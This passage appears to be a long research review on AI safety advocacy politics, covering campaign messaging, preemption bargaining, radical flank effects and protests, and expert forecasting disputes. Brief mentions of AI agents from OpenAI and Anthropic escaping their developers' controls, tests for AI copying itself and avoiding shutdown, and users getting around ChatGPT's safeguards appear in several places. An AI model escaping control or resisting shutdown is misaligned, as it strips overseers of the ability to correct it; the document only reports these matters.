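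The results also depend on time and place. Participants' written answers showed a surge of anger about child safety at the height of a scandal over the use of the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. The trial took place before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped control, and those disclosures may have made a catastrophe easier to imagine. Some readers may also distrust the environmental result because the lab's donors include the Climate Emergency Fund and the lab's founder worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Registering the plans in advance reduces the room for bias but can't guarantee that every message was equally well written.

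A separate study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025), tested messages on 1,063 people, and extinction was again the weakest. Messages about jobs and children did best, whereas in the British trial jobs came well behind the environment. Campaigners therefore have good reason not to begin with extinction, but it is still unclear what they should begin with.

The LessWrong post describes the same pattern in real campaigns. About 300 people came to Pause AI's largest protest, while a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair, because marching through London takes far more effort than signing a petition. But the petition stopped the data centre, while the marchers are still a long way from achieving their aim.

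Campaigners may not have to choose between warning about present harms and warning about future ones. Neuroscience News reports on three experiments with 10,800 participants, in which headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a single story persuaded men and women on both sides of politics to support safety guardrails. The story moved from jobs, data centres and harm to children to the Hugging Face attack, and then to future catastrophes. Focus groups can't show how many voters would react this way, but the result suggests that people will listen to a warning about catastrophe if it follows an argument about things they already care about.

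### Splitting over a second issue

A persuasive story can bring people into an alliance without settling which laws they want. In the United States, the main test of this has become preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. As Leicht describes it, the draft would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and given more money and authority to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, it would have preempted many state laws on AI development, which AI companies had long wanted.

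Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that left out the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. Leicht, who liked the draft, offers two explanations. The groups thought they would get a better deal by waiting, and they had committed themselves to the alliance that defeated a proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. That alliance included labour unions, child-safety groups and right-wing populists, most of whom would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on frontier AI. Leicht thinks the alliance is very good at blocking legislation but hard to redirect towards passing it.

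The following example shows how allies can prevent a deal that both negotiating sides want. The values are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome for that group.

| Group | No federal law | Federal standard with preemption | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| AI industry | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Labour and child-safety groups | 5 | 2 | −3 |

If safety advocates and industry consider only these values, they will sign, because both gain. Labour and child-safety groups lose, because the deal removes state laws they depend on. Suppose these groups would then stop helping the safety advocates, who value that future help at 4. Signing would be worth 6 − 4 = 2 to the safety advocates, less than the 3 they already have, so they would refuse and no law would pass. They would sign only if they valued that help at less than 3.

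Industry could try to rescue the deal by offering the safety advocates more. It gains 2 from the original terms, and the advocates need slightly more than 1 to support it. If industry accepted stricter audits that reduced its payoff by 1.5 and raised the advocates' by 1.5, the advocates would end up with 3.5 and industry with 4.5, so both would prefer the deal to no law. Labour and child-safety groups would still lose 3.

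The negotiators could instead leave state laws on work and child safety in place. If that returned the allies to 5 and took 1.5 from industry, industry would still gain 0.5, and the safety advocates would get the full 6 without losing anyone's support. Whether a real bill could do this depends on which state laws the companies most want to remove.

Safety advocates might also refuse because they expect a better offer. If they thought waiting was worth 7, they would turn down a deal worth 6 even if their allies had no view on preemption. A draft that exempted the allies' favourite laws would help distinguish the two motives. If the advocates accepted it, their allies had probably been the obstacle, but if they still refused, they were probably waiting for a better offer.

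Allies can also split on issues other than preemption. Leicht has met some potential donors to AI safety who want companies to keep frontier models largely for internal use, some who think gradual public release is the only safe approach, and some who want the government to nationalise the companies. He recommends many separate organisations, so that each can work with a different part of the political spectrum.

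In the bargaining example, a safety group with no labour or child-safety allies to lose would gain 3 by signing. But if several safety groups negotiated separately, industry could make its deal with whichever asked for the least. Leicht also takes seriously the argument for keeping everyone together, which is that Democrats are the party most likely to regulate AI and can't build a majority against labour and child-safety groups.

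### Distrust of money and motives

Politicians treat a protest as evidence of what voters who stayed at home think. If 5,000 people turn up of their own accord, a senator may conclude that many more people agree with them. The same crowd is much weaker evidence if a wealthy donor paid to recruit and organise it. Leicht therefore worries about astroturfing, the manufacture of apparent grassroots support. He reports that senior officials in the Trump administration already track who funds AI safety groups, and he fears that they would dismiss genuine public concern as well if the same money built a protest movement.

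This advice is hard to reconcile with Olson's theory that large groups rarely organise unless somebody bears the cost, because Leicht thinks paying for a movement makes it less believable. One reader accused him of wanting a small group in San Francisco to decide who may talk about a danger to everyone's children, and asked what mass movement had ever succeeded without the masses. Leicht replied that he objected only to deliberately constructing a movement, not to people getting involved.

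That distinction is hard to apply, because unions also pay organisers and few people call them fake. A better test might be whether a group's members would carry on if the donor withdrew. A coalition whose members paid most of its costs could pass this test. If politicians still dismissed it, funding would not be their real reason.

Distrust also divides safety advocates from the accelerationists they would need to bargain with. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht asks why the "tech right", the technology investors and officials allied with Trump, attacks AI safety advocates more than it attacks populists who are much more hostile to technology. He answers that the populists, unlike the safety advocates, are inside the Republican Party. When David Sacks, then the leading member of the tech right in the White House, criticised effective altruists, no Republican senator took it personally. If he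 had been as dismissive about jobs or children's mental health, powerful members of his own party would have turned on him. The tech right can therefore most safely attack the people it could most easily make a deal with.

Leicht acknowledges that old quarrels in Silicon Valley and mistakes by safety advocates also contribute to the attacks. If his explanation is right, the attacks should become less frequent, or at least more careful, as prominent Republicans take up AI safety. If they don't, personal hostility or sincere disagreement would explain them better.

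More money may increase the suspicion on both sides. Rival groups spent heavily for and against Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety legislation, in a 2026 Democratic primary in New York, which he lost. Leicht thinks contests like this frighten other politicians away from the subject.

Groups that distrust each other can still cooperate. Most of the unions and right-wing populists who opposed the 2025 moratorium probably had little faith in each other's motives, but they didn't need it because each could check how senators had voted. Trust matters more when allies have to rely on one another for years, for example to keep defending a law after securing their own part of it.

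### Words that hide disagreement

The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the term "conflationary alliance" for an alliance that depends on people using one word for several different things. He developed the idea after asking people what they meant by "consciousness". They all thought it was important, but they gave many different answers. Members of such an alliance have a reason to leave the word vague, since a clear definition would show some of them that they had been supporting someone else's cause.

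A protest march in London in February 2026 brought together people who wanted different things. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* describes how Pause AI organised it with a new group called Pull the Plug. Maxime Fournes, the head of Pause AI, told the marchers that they had different concerns but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Pause AI wants a pause in frontier development. Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop, and an assembly could decide to carry on. One musician on the march suggested permitting only legitimate uses of AI, which would not necessarily slow research.

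But the organisers didn't try to conceal these differences. They ended the day with small discussion groups and welcomed respectful disagreement, whereas members of a conflationary alliance would be expected to avoid the subject. Drafting the shared demand as a bill would be a good test. If most of the groups still supported it, the slogan was a convenient summary of something they really agreed on, but if they left after reading the text, their cooperation had depended on the slogan's vagueness.

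The phrase "safety guardrails", which won over both sides in Engagious' focus groups, would also be a good candidate for this test. A conservative might take it to mean protecting children, and a liberal protecting workers. Both would tell a pollster they were in favour, but neither would necessarily support compulsory testing of frontier models.

Vague language can help at the start, as it did with the 2023 extinction statement, but it gives legislators nothing to put into a law.

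Labour unions and AI companies both knew what preemption meant and disagreed about whether they wanted it, so ambiguity does not explain why the Trahan–Obernolte draft failed to win over the safety groups' allies. The alliance against the 2025 moratorium also had a precise demand, that senators vote no, although its members had incompatible reasons for it. Critch's idea is therefore most useful for alliances that have not yet had to choose a policy.

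### The case for narrow groups

Leicht proposes a collection of small organisations as an alternative to a mass movement. Each would speak for a particular group about a particular problem. His model is Encode, which campaigns on behalf of young people and has made progress with legislation against child sexual abuse material. He suggests that others could represent workers affected by automation or artists worried about copyright.

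Such groups avoid several difficulties that a general movement faces. Their members have a personal stake, which makes them easier to recruit, and they can see whether a law on their subject has passed. Their motives are also easy to understand, as when an organisation of artists campaigns on copyright. If a Pause AI protest goes badly, opponents will find it harder to blame a youth organisation that never presented itself as part of an AI safety movement.

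The Social Change Lab regards the fragmentation of campaigns against AI as a weakness, whereas Leicht thinks it protects each campaign from the others' mistakes. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), the lab described existing campaigns as scattered and local, and contrasted them with the climate movement, which had joined separate grievances into a worldwide call for action.

Narrow campaigns sometimes lead to broad laws. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the example of Molly Russell, a British girl whose father campaigned about the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her before she died. Public attention began with one family and one platform, but the Online Safety Act that followed imposed wide duties on internet companies and let the regulator extend its codes without new legislation. The author hopes that campaigns about children or jobs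 could similarly create systems for testing, incident reporting and independent oversight that governments could later apply to frontier AI, but calls this the least proven part of his argument. A law against abusive images can work without anyone testing whether a frontier model might evade human control.

Narrow groups may also be the least willing to compromise. In the bargaining example, labour and child-safety groups are the ones that lose from the deal, and their departure would stop it. An organisation that exists to defend artists' copyright would fail its members if it traded state copyright protections for audits of frontier models. A country with many such groups might pass good laws on each of their subjects and still have no law on the most dangerous systems, unless somebody wrote one that left the groups' protections alone.

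## Do radicals help or harm moderates?

Leicht wants AI campaigns to stay separate partly because one group's bad protest could discredit the others. Researchers who study other movements have found that radicals sometimes help their moderate allies instead. A *radical flank effect* is any change in support for moderates caused by radicals on the same side. It is positive when radicals make moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative when people hold the radicals' behaviour against the moderates.

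Waging Nonviolence (2022) gives a likely example of the negative effect. Extinction Rebellion once disrupted a train station in a mainly working-class area at rush hour, and ugly videos of it may have hurt the whole British climate movement by making activists look privileged and middle-class. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) cites a positive example from the Texas women's movement, whose moderates won over politicians by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals.

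A group can be radical in what it demands or in how it campaigns. Pause AI wants frontier development to stop but forbids its members from doing anything illegal, so it is radical only in its demands.

### Evidence from other movements

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in a 1984 article on the funding of American civil rights groups, and returned to the subject in a 1988 book. According to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), the book compares the outside income of seven organisations between 1952 and 1970, from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, while the two most radical groups lost income after 1965. Haines concluded that white donors had reacted to black radicals by giving more to moderates, rather than turning against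 the movement. He also argued that the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 met long-standing moderate demands, such as protection of the right to vote, when many black Americans seemed to have lost patience with gradual, legal methods.

Morgan points out that 46% of Haines's income figures were estimated or missing. Haines also left out the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, although he credited them with making moderates more acceptable. Donations might have risen anyway as civil rights became a national issue. Chenoweth and Schock add that a movement can raise more money without getting closer to its political aims.

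Experiments can separate the radicals' influence from that of other events. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one about animal rights with 1,116 participants and one about the climate with 1,656. Participants first read about a group whose demands and tactics varied at random. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

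| What participants first read about | Support for moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demands, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Reading about radical tactics raised average support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second. Both effects are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person who had not roughly 54% of the time. Radical demands made no reliable difference to support in either experiment.

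In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain. Support for the wider cause did not change. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. Someone who hears about the moderates months later may remember that activists threw stones but not which group did.

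A British survey tested whether a real disruptive campaign changed support for moderates. Between 7 and 11 November 2022, Just Stop Oil members repeatedly blocked the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. YouGov questioned 1,415 people shortly before and after. The share who supported the goals of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. Ostarek and colleagues published the results in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024, after Social Change Lab had released a report on the same surveys. Climate Emergency Fund, which funds disruptive protest, converts the rise into 2.02 million extra supporters in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026*.

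That number overstates the protesters' effect, because the United Nations climate summit COP27 took place at the same time. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which is better evidence, but the link was weak. The average awareness score rose by 0.21, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02, a third of the 0.06 rise in the average support score. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil did not go with greater support for climate policies, and there were faint signs that it made people who were already unsympathetic more hostile to those policies.

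### When the effect fails

The largest experiment on the question found no benefit for moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested four kinds of protest, from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure, on 8,001 French citizens. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax. Support for a more moderate climate group did not rise. Two smaller studies described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, also found that extreme tactics alienated people from the activists, but found no harm to the wider cause. The evidence that radicals lose support is therefore much stronger than the evidence that moderates gain it.

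Violence has a worse record. Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government or win independence. Campaigns were no more likely to succeed when an armed group was active at the same time. They also tended to have lower participation, which was associated with a lower chance of success. Overthrowing a dictator is very different from regulating an industry, but any movement that depends on turnout has reason to worry that violence will frighten people away.

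The results may be mixed because moderates benefit only if the public can tell them apart from the radicals. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates could increase this benefit by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals, and that opponents could cancel or reverse it by persuading people that the two groups are the same. Social Change Lab likewise thinks the effect may work best in large movements with clear differences between factions. Neither team tested this condition directly.

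Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disruptive protest raises support for a moderate group by 4 percentage points among people who can tell the group from the radicals, and lowers it by 8 points among people who can't. The group gains support overall only if more than two thirds of the public can tell them apart. If half can, its support falls by 2 points.

### Two camps in AI safety

Probably few people can make this distinction for AI. Even professional journalists have trouble with it. AFP's guide put Amodei and Tegmark in the same "doomer" camp. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make online content about AI safety, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that the public usually responds to the community with "Who are you guys?" The most visible protest groups also have similar names: Pause AI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race.

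Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, divides people who say they belong to that community into two camps. Camp A would "race to superintelligence safely", because its members think someone will build it anyway and would rather their own company or country did so first. Camp B would not race at all. Members of both camps signed the 2023 extinction statement, so a signature didn't show which camp someone was in. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence made the difference clearer. Tegmark offered the call to the head of every American frontier AI company, and none signed.

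Some readers welcomed the division. One thought it would break up what Critch calls a conflationary alliance, since the 2023 statement had grouped people who wanted to prevent superintelligence with people who were building it. Others thought it would harden the groups it described. One reader complained that it ignored the difference between never building superintelligence and waiting until it is safe. Defenders replied that both views recommend stopping for now. Another reader proposed a third group, people who want enough resources for both alignment and a halt because they are so unsure whether either can succeed. A critic called this group "fake" and said that almost nobody who claimed the position acted on it.

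The 2025 statement also divided readers. A commenter from OpenAI said that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is, and that a prohibition would probably drive its development into secrecy. Tegmark answers that lawyers can settle the definitions once there is political will for a ban. A reader who had signed the 2023 statement objected to requiring public support, because the public had opposed seat belts and the smallpox vaccine.

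The main problem for moderates is that Tegmark's division between Camp A and Camp B also splits them. He says Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments and Camp B binding safety standards, like those for medicines. A person who wants compulsory audits but no general halt agrees with Camp B about regulation but not about stopping. Adopting this division would help the public tell Amodei from Yudkowsky, but not tell a supporter of audits from either of them.

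Company staff are a better audience in this respect because they know the groups well. An executive who faces protesters demanding a shutdown may find it easier to agree to the cheap safeguards that Shlegeris proposes. This may give moderates like him a reason to value radical projects, although the studies above covered donors and the public, not companies.

### Small protests and a firebomb

Protests against AI have grown from a very low base. In 2024, Holly Elmore, who runs Pause AI's American branch, said its protests were often very small because people who understood AI safety tended not to like protesting. By early 2026 the organisation's largest protest had drawn about 300 people. In March, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined a Stop the AI Race march outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, where Soares spoke.

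Low turnout doesn't rule out a radical flank effect. Just Stop Oil often put only one or two people on each gantry, yet by the end of a week of these protests, 92% of respondents said they had heard of the group. AI protests have mostly not been disruptive. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes hunger strikes in 2025, including a week-long one outside Google DeepMind's London offices by Michaël Trazzi, who had found a brief Pause AI protest too easy to ignore. A hunger strike is a radical tactic, but it hurts the striker rather than the public, so experiments about protesters who block roads or throw stones may not predict its effects well.

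If the experiments carry over to AI, Pause AI's demand for a halt will do little for moderates' popularity, since radical demands without radical tactics had no reliable effect on support. A more disruptive group might help them more. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy.

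Radical tactics can also turn violent. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat attributed to an activist who was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and Pause AI condemned violence. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on Pause AI's public chat server. Within two days police arrested two more people over a shooting at the house, but they reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

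Pause AI condemned the attack "unequivocally", as did many others who work on AI. More disturbingly, social media users, many under their full names, joked about the attack or offered to help pay the suspect's bail. Transformer compares this to the admiration for the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. The posts show that some people enjoyed the attack on an AI executive, but not how many did, or whether any became more willing to support an audit law.

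The attack tests how well moderates can separate themselves from radicals. Anyone can post on a public chat server, so the suspect's 34 messages are weak evidence about Pause AI, but its opponents can easily use them to link it to him. Moderate groups can respond by clearly distancing themselves from radicals. The Center for AI Safety did this in an earlier case, when it parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after about two weeks. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted the wording.

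There is no direct evidence about AI yet. The studies above concern civil rights, animals, the climate and armed rebellion, so applying them to Pause AI or the firebombing is extrapolation. In NBC's exit poll seven months after the attack, two thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good, so the attack evidently did not create lasting sympathy for the industry. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had escaped control in the meantime, and people who distrust AI do not necessarily support moderate groups. Researchers would need to ask the same people, before and after a protest, about AI organisations they can name, as YouGov did with Friends of the Earth. An attack comes without warning, so researchers would have to survey people regularly to have a baseline.

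### A radical flank for speed

The accelerationist side also has radicals who could make others look moderate. A company that accepts voluntary testing can seem cautious next to a manifesto that calls slowing AI a form of murder. AFP's guide placed OpenAI and other big technology companies in a "cautious middle", which is consistent with a positive flank effect. However, one news agency's classification can't show that the manifesto made these companies look moderate, and their own talk about safety may explain the classification just as well.

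The experiments give some reason to doubt that the effect is strong here. Andreessen and Beff are radical in what they want and how they write, but they don't use disruptive tactics such as blocking roads. The accelerationists' most forceful tactic is election spending. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. Money on this scale can make politicians afraid to regulate AI, even if voters have never heard of the donors. This intimidation doesn't require anyone to think better of a moderate technology company by contrast.

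Moderate accelerationists are also hard to tell from radical ones. The backers of Leading the Future include both Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Brockman. Voters who learned this might judge OpenAI by its president's allies. An experiment could partly answer whether radicals help or harm moderates by showing people either Andreessen's manifesto or a neutral text about AI, then asking both groups what they think of the same AI company's proposal for voluntary testing.

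## Can opposing experts agree on a shared position?

Most voters can't tell one AI faction from another, but experts usually know whom they disagree with, and since 2023 some have tried to settle their differences directly. They can agree on facts (such as whether current models deceive users in tests), on predictions (such as when AI will do research without human help), or on policy. One kind of agreement doesn't guarantee another. For example, two people whose forecasts differ a hundredfold can both want companies to publish their test results.

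### AI ethics and AI safety

The pause letter of March 2023 exposed a rivalry between AI ethics and AI safety. Bristow and colleagues recall that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce AI's harms to society. These critics thought the signatories gave too much attention to speculative risks and overlooked the damage the industry was already doing.

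In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics rather than AI safety. He had expected each community to accuse the other of stealing attention. He says he sympathises mostly with AI safety, and he gives examples rather than a systematic count, so the imbalance may be smaller than it looked to him.

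The complaint assumes that the public has a fixed amount of attention for AI's dangers, so that more talk of extinction leaves less for biased software. But talk of extinction might interest more people in AI's dangers generally, and Häggström cites two preliminary studies that support this possibility. In one, Grunewald found that attention to AI ethics, and resources for it, grew during the rest of 2023, although other events could explain the growth. In the other, an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety were more willing to support work on present harms. Concern about immediate harms also did not fall in the headline experiments described earlier. The complaint is therefore probably wrong about the public, though it could still be right about a legislature that has time for only one AI bill.

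Häggström also speculates that habit and left-wing politics lead some AI ethicists to dismiss existential risk. This seems a poor way to win allies, since people who find the argument for extinction risk weak will dislike being told that their politics have blinded them. More usefully, he suggests that his own side say less about people who might live thousands of years from now and more about the danger to people alive today.

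Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, tried to avoid the argument about extinction altogether. They looked for policies that each community could support for its own reasons, and proposed six:

- more AI expertise in government
- better methods for measuring what AI systems can do
- independent audits
- a public system for tracking incidents
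- compulsory disclosure by developers of high-stakes AI
- clear liability for harm

Some of the proposals were specific. For example, federal agencies could require an independent certificate for AI systems they buy, and a public body could oversee the auditors, as one already does for American financial auditors.

An auditor checking hiring software for racial bias and one checking a frontier model for deception both need access to the system, reliable tests and independence from its maker. The two communities could help establish such auditors together, even if they later disagree about which systems to audit first.

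Disclosure and incident reporting have made the most progress, since some American states now require both from frontier developers. Groups concerned with present harms and groups concerned with catastrophe worked together against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, although opposing it was not one of Arnold and Toner's proposals. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan still found no concrete federal action on transparency or auditing.

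Some AI ethicists reject the alliance. Émile Torres argues that AI safety and accelerationism grew out of the same futurist movements, and that safety advocates will join the race to superintelligence once they think they have solved alignment. Häggström strongly disagrees, but concedes that the heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement and then raced ahead. Agreeing on policies doesn't guarantee that allies won't change sides later, but audits required by law would continue even if they did.

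Häggström ends with an appeal that Alexander made in December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Users had already learned to get around the safeguards meant to stop it from giving drug recipes or repeating racist slurs. Alexander pointed out that AI companies did not know how to control their own systems, so neither those who wanted less racist AI nor those who feared being killed by it could get what they wanted. Both communities could accept this fact without agreeing on what would happen next.

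### Eight weeks of structured argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out why people disagree about the predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament the institute held in 2022. Specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, discussed threats to humanity for four months. Although both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, neither materially changed the other's views. The median AI specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

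Alexander and others suspected that the superforecasters had not had enough time to absorb the arguments. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report on a second attempt, in April and May 2023. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The institute chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. It picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the two groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

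The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk. For eight weeks, the participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls they summarised each other's views and then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100. The participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of them, then about an hour on each of four of the most promising. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

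The institute defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives participants' estimates of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because of the political response to AI, not the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to take the danger seriously.

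#### Why they moved so little

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. One of the questions expected to narrow it most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

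Even an important question may do so little to bring opponents closer for a mathematical reason. If a person reasons consistently, her current estimate is already the average of what she would believe after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two opponents both give a dangerous test result a 20% chance. The concerned one's estimate would rise from 25% to 40% if it happened and fall to 21.25% if it didn't. The sceptic's would rise from 1% to 3% or fall to 0.5%. The gap between them would then be either 37 or 20.75 points, which averages 24 points when weighted by the chance of each result, the same gap they started with. They can expect a question to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters often agreed about AI's near future, so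 there may have been few such questions.

The two groups disagreed much more about the distant future. Both thought that AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100, with a median estimate of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including very low human wellbeing. These estimates are surprisingly close, but the question is much broader than extinction this century.

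The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began with the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, one reader argued that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it. Another accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and the group's own argument had failed to persuade people selected for good forecasting. Long arguments do deserve suspicion, but superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolved within about two years, and nobody knows how well their skill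 carries over to forecasts about 2100.

Such stubbornness may not be unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars' responses reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% called the matter complicated. Some of those scholars had learned when each theory applied, which is useful even if nobody changes sides.

One sceptic in the AI study thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, since both were far too high. The sceptics' median estimate for such an event by 2100 was 1%, and the other group's was 32%. If many sceptics shared this view, the two groups could have agreed on precautions without narrowing the gap in their forecasts. The institute had asked them to look for evidence that would change their forecasts, not for a policy they could all support.

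The sceptics had also said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their developers' controls, which was a partial demonstration. The institute could now ask the same 22 people whether these escapes changed their minds.

### Mechanisms more than values

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement without bringing anyone together. They collected what guests said about AI's risks in 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview programme, from 2018 to March 2026. Two language models broke each guest's argument into its premises, including some left unstated, and a third combined their results. The models sorted the premises into claims about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values.

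They then compared opposing arguments to find the first point of disagreement. For example, LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. But they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a network of well-behaved AI systems could make a disaster recoverable.

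The table covers 7,477 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk. If each type of premise were equally likely to cause disagreement, the two columns would match.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements are about causes or forecasts. Koçak and colleagues point out that the adversarial collaboration reached a similar conclusion by a very different method. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. But extracting an argument is easier than deciding whether a dispute is about causes or values, and the guests on one technology podcast are not a representative sample of people who work on AI. Values may matter more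 in the dispute between the ethics and safety camps. When guests discussed AI companions and human relationships, values and definitions caused a larger share of the disagreements than expected, although there were too few arguments for the difference to be statistically significant.

The finding is encouraging for people who want a shared position, because research can test causal claims. But it covers only what guests believe about the danger, and not what they would give up to avoid it. Even if LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed that a pause would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, their values could lead them to disagree about whether this was worth a ten-year delay in curing diseases.

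### Opponents who write together

Some opponents have worked together on policy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Californian AI safety bill, in September 2024. In October, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed the bill, and Kokotajlo, who had supported it, published a joint proposal in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They said they still disagreed about the bill but were both deeply uncertain about how quickly AI would advance. They argued that the public could not sensibly decide whether to regulate systems that companies were building in secret.

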